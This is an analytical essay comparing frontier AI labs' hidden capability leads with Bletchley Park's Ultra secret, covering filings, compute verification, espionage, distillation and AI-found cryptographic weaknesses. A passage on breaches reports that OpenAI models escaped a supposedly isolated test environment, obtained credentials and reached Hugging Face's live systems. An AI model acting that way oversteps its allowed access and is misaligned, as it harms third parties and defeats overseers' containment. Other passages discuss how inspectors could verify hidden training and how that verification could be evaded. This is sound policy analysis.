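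The table combines figures from the 338-page document, as reported by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), with later figures for the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the revenue for that quarter, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives the computing cost.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs | Costs as a share of revenue |
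|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $7.8 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 59% |

A competitor can learn a good deal from a company's finances. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more on computing in three months than it had in all of 2025. It had about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to.

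The filing also gives some idea of the company's future computing power. 虎嗅网 counted more than $530 billion in commitments over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Both used the same filing but apparently differed over what to count. A rival could infer from either figure that Anthropic intends to keep growing very fast.

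Anthropic also said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These numbers are hard to interpret, because more code does not mean proportionally more progress. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

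Anthropic can meet the twofold threshold in its safety policy either by observing that much acceleration or by expecting it. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A competitor could conclude that Anthropic expected to move much faster, but could not tell how good its best model already was.

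Anthropic's filing publicly discloses much about its strategy and risks, which Bletchley Park never had to do. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic warned it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Six of the nine safety risks that 虎嗅网 counted in the filing concern AI itself, including AI that improves itself without much human help.

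However, securities law is a limited tool for exposing a hidden lead. It requires a company to tell investors about its business, but a lab can do that honestly without publishing an unreleased model's test scores or explaining how it trained the model. A lab that stays private or belongs to a government doesn't have to file a prospectus.

### Why spending does not show who is ahead

Until recently, many outsiders treated computing power as the best available guide to AI progress. Axios quoted Peter Gostev of Arena AI, which compares models, advising people to watch compute, because any new breakthrough had probably come from using more of it.

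On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence against this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates had been much higher, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

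A training run of 10^26 operations is small for these companies. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so the run would take one chip about 2.9 million days. With 29,000 chips it would take 100 days. Those chips would provide less than 2 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI, and they would need about 40 megawatts, a twenty-fifth of what a gigawatt site uses. Satellite images can show that the site exists, but they can't show that a small part of it is training an unusually good model.

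Estimates based on prices have also been far off. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had tried to work out how Anthropic trained some of its Opus models by asking what size of model would fit their prices and likely profit margins. He had guessed that the training took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's disclosure, he halved the guess to 25,000 and cut his estimate of the model's size by about a third.

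Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all, and Nesov thinks the strongest may well have used more than 10^26 operations. The training total also leaves out the experiments behind the better algorithms, and those experiments may have used far more computing power than the final run. A lab with very few chips would therefore struggle to repeat the achievement from scratch.

Ranking labs by their chips can also put them in the wrong order, as it would have with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. Yet by April 2026 it had Claude Mythos Preview, and in November its Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

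Even the chip counts are rough. Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 and 2.5 million H100s, because Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products, and does not publish the split.

### The figures that labs chose to publish

Two labs have recently given outsiders more direct evidence of the level they have reached. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

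Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until about February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, yet it had been improving its models much faster by this measure for nine months, and the public found out only because the company published the numbers.

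It isn't clear how much the change mattered. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR put the acceleration at four to ten times, but that progress on capability tests had not sped up to match, and that researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Its lowest point is the most capable system Anthropic uses internally, which the company does not sell. So competitors now know that this system exists and roughly how its loss compares with that of earlier Claude models. They can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because each lab measures loss on its own data.

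The figure would not settle the matter even if both labs used the same data, because later stages of training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. By Faisal's account, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, which should have made it the better model, but it scored 137 against o3's 149.

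The labs have the same difficulty judging one another. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, notes that the company can't check this because it can't see their training data.

Outsiders can measure a lag quite well when both sides have released their models. Epoch AI found that models with freely downloadable weights trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A lead in internal models is much harder to measure, and spending is only weak evidence of its size. A rival can rule out some possibilities, such as a company with a few hundred chips being far ahead of everyone, but a wide range of possible leads remains.

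### Finding a model that never leaves the company

A government might try to close this gap by inspecting data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a lab can spread one training run over many sites.

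Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption would reliably show this if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors. It is also harder to tell when labs switch chips between tasks. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to a source who spoke to Axios, so a data centre can be busy all day while switching between training and serving customers.

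Inspectors with more access could do better. A data centre could keep a register of every job it runs, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers both sides trusted. If the jobs they confirmed accounted for nearly all of the chips' available time, too little would be left for a large secret training run. But this method only limits how much training a country can hide. As algorithms improve, the same amount of hidden training produces a better model, which Scher and Thiergart list among the core difficulties of verification.

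Detecting a finished model is a separate problem, since a lab may have trained it before inspectors arrived and now only be running it. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy in use, because inspectors would have to know every place where one was running. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This could work if the model's owner agreed, but it would not help a rival find out from a distance whether such a model existed.

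They are more hopeful about interviews and programmes that protect whistleblowers. An employee can explain what an internal model can do, which nobody can learn by counting chips.

When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and journalists soon find out what it can do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that when a company uses a model only internally, outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither provides for an independent check. A federal bill from the same year would let regulators demand a model's code and weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask.

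In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that labs regularly report how they divide their computing power between customers and different kinds of research, and that independent auditors verify the reports. They describe this as the first step towards slowing AI development. The reports would show which labs were putting the most computing power into developing better models, but not which had succeeded.

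### Smaller secret programmes and hidden methods

Kaplan's figures also weaken the argument that a serious AI programme can't be hidden. If 29,000 chips are enough to train a frontier model, a state could put them in a few ordinary data centres or in a small part of a large one. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on tracking computing power, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than people had assumed.

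Nesov was less alarmed, because the most dangerous abilities may need more computing power than the average Claude model. He guessed that recent improvements have cut the requirement about threefold, but that matching Fable 5.0 would still take roughly 10^26 operations. A secret programme would also need Anthropic's algorithms or equally good ones, which a state without a large research effort would probably have to steal.

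Such a state can learn almost nothing about methods from visible spending. A rival that reads Kaplan's post learns that someone has found a much cheaper way to train a good model, but not what it is. Knowing that such a method exists may encourage the rival to look for one. Both labs thought carefully before publishing even this much. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also accepted that disclosing training compute had a competitive downside.

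Neither company published the algorithms behind its results. They are in the labs' code and in the memories of their researchers, some of whom will eventually join a competitor.

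## One agency and many firms

Polish, French and American services also worked on Enigma or saw the results, and a Soviet spy at Bletchley passed some of the results to Moscow. Ultra survived this because all these governments wanted Germany to lose the war and were no worse off if an ally could read Enigma too. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, so a leader loses part of its advantage whenever another lab catches up, even if the public never hears about it.

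### The Allies who shared Ultra

After Germany conquered Poland in 1939, several of the Poles who had broken Enigma escaped to France. They worked for French intelligence at a château near Paris and exchanged solved keys with Bletchley. When France fell, they carried on in secret in the south, which German troops did not occupy until November 1942. In March 1943 the Germans caught the former head of the Polish cipher bureau and some of his staff as they tried to reach Spain. By then, people who knew how to break Enigma had spent more than two years in defeated France, and Germany still did not learn the method.

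Britain brought in the Americans gradually. A small US mission visited Bletchley in early 1941, while the United States was still neutral, and learned something about the attack on Enigma. In October 1942 the Holden Agreement gave the Americans overall responsibility for Japanese naval codes. On 17 May 1943 the US War Department and the Government Code and Cypher School signed the BRUSA agreement, in which they agreed to exchange staff and follow joint rules for handling and distributing the intelligence. Britain would concentrate on German and Italian ciphers, and the US Army on Japanese ones. The UKUSA agreement of 1946 continued the partnership in peacetime.

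Britain took a risk by sharing Ultra with the United States, because a careless American could have alerted Germany as easily as a careless Briton. But it gained a lot from the US Navy, which built more than 100 fast bombes for the four-rotor Enigma. A decrypt was also just as useful to the Admiralty after Washington had read it. A lab that gave a competitor its training methods would run the same risk of exposure and would also make the competitor stronger.

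### What Cairncross gave Moscow

Britain passed some intelligence from Ultra to the Soviet Union but disguised its source. John Cairncross, who translated German at Bletchley, gave Moscow much more. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) describes the confession Cairncross made in 1964 to MI5, Britain's security service. Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office. By his own account, his controller became enthusiastic only once he reached Bletchley, and wanted anything that revealed German intentions on the Eastern Front. Cairncross said he wrote summaries of decrypts and never handed over copies. He admitted, shamefacedly, that he had taken £100 for information about a German attack on a Russian town.

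The Soviet records are hard to reconcile with this. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* cites a KGB archive count of 5,832 documents that Cairncross supplied between 1941 and 1945. Some may have been Cabinet papers, since he worked for a minister before Bletchley and admitted handing over a few. But he told MI5 that he passed on only summaries in his next job after Bletchley, at the foreign intelligence service MI6. His interviewer believed him because "he is not a good liar", although Cairncross had spied on his employers for 15 years.

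*The Mitrokhin Archive*, a 1999 history based on KGB files, credits John Cairncross's decrypts with helping the Soviet air force destroy more than 500 German aircraft on the ground before the Battle of Kursk. That number is probably too high, because air forces on all sides overcounted. Moscow distrusted most of what Cairncross sent until 1943.

Cairncross said in his autobiography, according to EBSCO's *John Cairncross*, that he had tried to stop spying because he believed Britain would not deliberately withhold such information from an ally. He started again when he found that it did. The explanation is self-serving, but an AI researcher who thinks the public or another government ought to know about a hidden model could reason the same way.

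The leak did little harm to Ultra itself. The Soviet Union was fighting most of the German army, so it had good reason to want Germany to go on trusting Enigma. A competitor that learned about an AI lab's best model might also keep quiet, but it would use what it learned to catch up.

### Penalties and job offers

British law allowed up to 14 years in prison for spying, and wartime law allowed the death penalty for helping the enemy. Yet Britain never prosecuted Cairncross. His confession was inadmissible, and he declined to return to Britain to make an admissible statement.

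American law punishes the theft of AI secrets almost as severely. Stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of both crimes for taking files about the company's AI technology.

AI researchers can resign and do much the same work for a rival. Bletchley's staff could not, because no company in wartime Britain sold decrypts. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company.

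Researchers who change jobs can't lawfully take documents or code, but they remember which experiments failed. Suppose a lab tried ten ways of improving a model and found one that worked. A researcher who knows which one can save a new employer months by showing little enthusiasm for the other nine, without revealing any details they promised to keep secret.

### Two refutations in October 2026

A lab can also lose its lead without a leak, if a rival makes the same discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science.

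The hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c greater than zero. Better algorithms might lower c, but under the hypothesis it could not approach zero as the puzzles grew.

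*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the main part of OpenAI's bound as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows with n, but its ratio to n shrinks toward zero, so no fixed c works.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates its discovery to 16 October. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens of output. That output would cost $1,750 at the price Anthropic had set for Claude Mythos Preview, $125 per million tokens. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, and its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, appeared on 26 October. Anthropic posted its paper the next day and described the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

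OpenAI must have had its proof by 25 October, so Anthropic was at most nine days ahead on this problem, and OpenAI may have been first. Fortnow reports that two outsiders, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

Neither lab had much reason to keep the result secret, because nobody could use it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out how large a puzzle has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every combination. Even the better version of the algorithm needs a puzzle with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The only reward was credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. A lab that found a fast way to break a cipher in use would have a reason to keep it secret, and might never learn that a rival had found the same method a week later.

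The two labs' models also learn from much the same published mathematics, and both labs like to attack famous problems. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, which its competitors can also read. Coincidences are less likely on a question that only one lab has thought to ask. They still happen on less public questions, as when both labs separately found weaknesses in cryptography that year.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

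Seven weeks earlier, the same companies had been involved in a more bitter case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there was a $1 million prize for proving whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges* that a rumour spread that Anthropic was about to announce a solution.

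The rumour was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had solved several related problems and part of this one. They had made slow progress for most of a year, then moved quickly from mid-August with the help of models from both companies.

OpenAI said openly that it took up the problem because of the rumour. Buckmaster said its researchers told him on 6 September that they had started only in the past week. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, running as many as 10,000 agents at once, had proved that the equations can blow up. The company said the computing cost at least about $2 million, and other estimates reached $22.5 million.

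Buckmaster objected that OpenAI's proof used the same approach as his work with Alpöge. The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the model had looked at those sessions, and OpenAI said no. He also asked whether it had been trained on them, and says he got no answer. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, said that neither the researchers nor the agents saw any of the pair's work until they published it on 7 September. He acknowledged that the pair had priority. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI wanted Alpöge's name off a paper because of his employer. Bubeck called the allegations against him false and inflammatory.

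Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question about training. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on an approach from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a model could have reached it without access to anyone's drafts.

Even by OpenAI's own account, a false rumour about a competitor was enough to make the company spend millions of dollars on a problem, and it had the answer within about a week. News that a rival has a better general model is less useful, because it doesn't point to any particular experiment. For a single result, though, hiding that anyone is close may protect a lead almost as well as hiding the method.

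### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

GCHQ, the successor to the Government Code and Cypher School, lost a valuable lead in the 1970s even though it kept its secret well. Until then, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher had to share a secret key first, as German units did with their printed lists. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A recipient could publish instructions for enciphering messages that only the recipient could decipher.

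In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, found a practical way to do it. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encipher a message with the product, but deciphering it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to work them out from the product. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

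GCHQ shared the idea with the US National Security Agency but made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the principle and a method like Williamson's. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, devised RSA, which is very close to Cocks's scheme. None of them knew about the British work. GCHQ did not tell the public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, that it had been first.

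GCHQ kept the secret for almost 28 years, but its lead lasted less than seven years from Ellis's idea and less than four from Cocks's method. Better security would not have extended the lead, because the Americans reinvented the idea independently. They did so when few academics worked on cryptography, in the early 1970s, whereas a frontier lab can now put thousands of agents on a problem as soon as it looks promising.

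Britain could at least have used public-key cryptography while it was ahead. For GCHQ, the secrecy mainly meant that other people got the credit and the business.

### Paid access and downloadable models

A competitor with access to a better model can copy some of its ability by distillation. It sends the model a very large number of questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

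Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, they would have collected more than 16 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but a lot for teaching a particular skill such as programming.

Labs can block accounts and hide a model's working from customers, but they can't sell its answers without revealing them. Keeping the model internal almost completely stops competitors from learning from its answers. But if a lab trains its public models on those answers, competitors can still pick up some of the hidden model's ability from the public models.

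Other companies publish their models' weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised the full weights by the end of the month. Anyone who downloads the weights, including a rival state or company, can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. A hidden lead is therefore worth only its advantage over the best model that anyone can download.

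### How far behind the followers are

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models, whose owners do not release the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results for hacking.

| Test | Leading closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 known flaws in a browser component | 20 on average, for the most capable | 0 |
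| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 28.5 | step 17 |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 6 or 7, for the strongest | 1 |

The gap looks very different depending on the measure. Kimi K3 got a little over halfway through the network on average, which makes the gap seem small, but it never achieved the hardest outcome in the browser test. An attacker who can try ten times and needs to get in only once might not care whether one attempt succeeds or six do. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models.

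Epoch AI turns scores into time lags by looking up when the leader first reached a follower's score. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It estimates a similar lag of six to seven months for the hacking ability of downloadable models.

This method measures the lag from the date the leader's model became public. If the leader had already been using the model for three months, a measured lag of seven months is really ten. The follower may also have an unreleased model, which would shorten the real lag.

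Among the leading American labs the lag is harder to estimate, because they overtake one another from one release to the next and are strong at different things. Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, but its lead over OpenAI on the Exponential Time Hypothesis was nine days at most. A single figure for the gap between two labs would hide this variation, which matters to anyone hoping to keep a particular ability secret.

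### Break-ins and a hidden recorder

A rival that only wants to know how far ahead a lab is doesn't need to steal its model weights. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Anthropic lets outside researchers test its systems under an authorised programme. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said they reached salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

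Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of these systems, but said it had not touched customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and the company cut off access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The 12 hours therefore don't include those failed attempts.

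Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

If Anthropic is right, the most valuable secrets were safe. But a competitor could learn from staff messages that an unreleased model exists and roughly how good it is.

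Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which is still an allegation. According to the complaint, meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments. A recorder there could reveal how far ahead executives think they are, though probably not training code.

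A lab can also expose an internal model by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained passwords or similar credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of models "going rogue" and blame the people who had reduced the safeguards without properly isolating the test. The incident revealed what internal models could do on another company's systems, a risk that Bletchley did not face with its bombes.

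### The odds of keeping a secret

A small formula gives a feel for how the number of holders matters. Suppose that n groups have the same secret ability. In any month, each has a chance h of leaking it or of having an outsider match it. If these risks are independent, the secret lasts t months with probability

(1 − h)^(nt)

because it has to survive n separate risks in each of t months. With h at 2 per cent, one holder keeps the secret for 24 months with probability 0.98^24, or about 62 per cent. For five holders the figure is 0.98^120, or about 9 per cent. One holder has an even chance of lasting 34 months, and five have an even chance of lasting only about seven.

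Thousands of people kept Ultra secret from Germany, which is very hard to explain if each of them could have given away the whole secret. For 7,000 such people to have an even chance of keeping it for four years, or 336,000 person-months, each person's risk of leaking it would have to be about one in 485,000 per month. Most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, so few of them could have revealed the whole secret. The Allies were also lucky that Cairncross leaked to Moscow rather than to Germany.

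Counting organisations makes more sense, but their risks are not independent either. Suppose half of each holder's 2 per cent monthly risk comes from events that would expose all five at once, such as an academic publishing the method. Each month then brings one shared risk of 1 per cent and five separate risks of 1 per cent each. Over 24 months that makes 144 risks, and the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99^144, or about 24 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the holders' risks were independent.

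Uncertainty about h matters even more. Suppose h is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but five holders now have a 50 per cent chance of keeping the secret for two years, almost entirely because h might be zero. If a secret has already lasted for years, that is evidence that its h is low, but nobody could have been confident in 1940 that Ultra would last that long.

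The formula's worst fault for AI is that it treats leaks and matches alike, even though leaks come from groups that have an ability and matches come from groups that don't. In an invented example, one lab has a 0.5 per cent monthly chance of a leak, and each of its four rivals has a 3 per cent monthly chance of matching its ability. The probability that the lead stays secret and unmatched for two years is 0.995^24 × 0.97^96, or 4.8 per cent. Preventing every leak would raise it only to 5.4 per cent.

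Leaks can make matching easier, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did, so this calculation understates the value of security. The chance of a match also changes over time. A follower that is seven months behind is unlikely to catch up next month but very likely to reach the leader's present level within a year. Assuming a constant monthly risk therefore overstates the risk in the first few months and understates it in the second year.

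### Whether government control would restore Ultra's conditions

A government could reduce the number of holders by taking over the labs. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose this for a different reason in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that market incentives have led both companies to guard investors' interests instead of the public's.

A state-owned lab could do without customers, so competitors would have no answers from its models to distil. The government could also bind the lab's staff with secrecy laws. If it absorbed the other American labs, researchers could no longer move to a rival in San Francisco.

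Merging the American labs would still leave foreign rivals. In the example with four rivals, suppose that two are American and the government merges them with the leader. If nothing else changes, the chance of staying ahead in secret for two years rises from about 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Pooling the labs' chips and ideas might improve the odds further by increasing the lead, but the government would still probably lose its secret advantage within two years.

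The atomic bomb is a more useful precedent here than Ultra, because a rival could copy it. The US government controlled the whole programme and could threaten spies with execution. Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had been an ally in both cases, but it wanted its own bomb, whereas it had no wish to stop Britain reading German messages.

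Enriching uranium and making plutonium also took enormous factories, which slowed the Soviet project even though it had the design. The need for chips might slow AI projects in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Most countries therefore could not quickly match a nationalised American lab even if they stole its methods, but China might.

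A government that took over the labs would also have to decide what to share with its allies. Britain and the United States had a written agreement, BRUSA, and each had something the other needed. When a US order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the company shut off allied users, who had no warning and no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep downloadable models as a fallback. Keeping that fallback helps to sustain the use and development of open models, which makes it harder for the ally's protector to hold a hidden lead.

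## The cryptographic weaknesses AI labs found in 2026

From the summer of 2026, several AI labs privately told the US government that their models were making fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The government did not have to nationalise the labs to learn this, and the public officially heard about it only in December. This is the closest any episode in AI has come to Ultra, because a small group knew of weaknesses in ciphers that other people trusted.

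But Enigma protected the enemy's messages, while the ciphers the AI labs found weaknesses in also protect American banks, phones and companies. That changed what people who knew about the weaknesses could sensibly do with them.

### From private reports to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, is the fullest account of the early months. According to the article, at least three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that this work was going much faster than expected. The government asked them to pause it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. VandeHei names no sources for this, so it deserves more caution than the public statements that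 followed.

OpenAI seems to have stopped some research. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post about that week's events, quotes a 30 November article in The Information. According to the article, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff not to use the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been responding to the government's request, but that is a guess.

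By then rumours were spreading. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that some people expected AI to settle P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine whatever the labs might announce.

In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier said he had no inside information but expected any trouble to be in public-key cryptography. Public-key systems depend on tidy mathematical problems, the kind AI had been solving. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share a secret key, scramble data so irregularly that they leave much less structure to exploit. Schneier also noted that designers allow for mathematical breakthroughs, so a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real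 messages.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use, and called the danger "a significant threat". The same day, in a joint notice with two other government bodies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

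Valsorda (2026) suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the attack might be barely practical, so only a few rich organisations could afford to run it. In that case, the threat could be immediate for their targets without being widespread.

Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice that day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Financial Times linked the warning to the two labs' models. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but posed no immediate threat.

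The labs confirmed their part on 5 December, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on its website and the White House circulated. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

### Anthropic's published lattice result

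Many readers confused these findings with a result that Anthropic published on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards that, like HAWK, use lattices. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group found the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this type.

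In their joint statement, the labs said that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice result. The lattice result is about the new standards, and the undisclosed findings are about older ciphers that those standards will replace. Someone who confused the two might delay the switch to the new standards that the NSA was urging.

Doubt about the new standards is still reasonable. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's advice surprised him at first, because cryptographers have studied the new algorithms less than the old ones and AI might find more flaws in them. Valsorda was reassured that the labs were evidently looking for attacks on these standards and had found nothing better than a theoretical one. This is good evidence of what the models of late 2026 can find, but a better model could find more.

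Organisations can hedge with a hybrid method. Two computers agree on one secret using the old mathematics and another using lattices, then combine them into a single key, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. The NSA used to oppose hybrids but accepted one in its December guidance, and Valsorda took this as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

### Where Axios and the labs differ

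The labs said they had found weaknesses. VandeHei writes that they have not cracked encryption but believe they "plausibly COULD" if they used enough computing power. Both may be true, since a mathematical shortcut can enormously reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave it needing too much for anyone to have run it. But the Axios wording would also fit a promising line of research that has not yet produced an attack. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, which makes that less likely.

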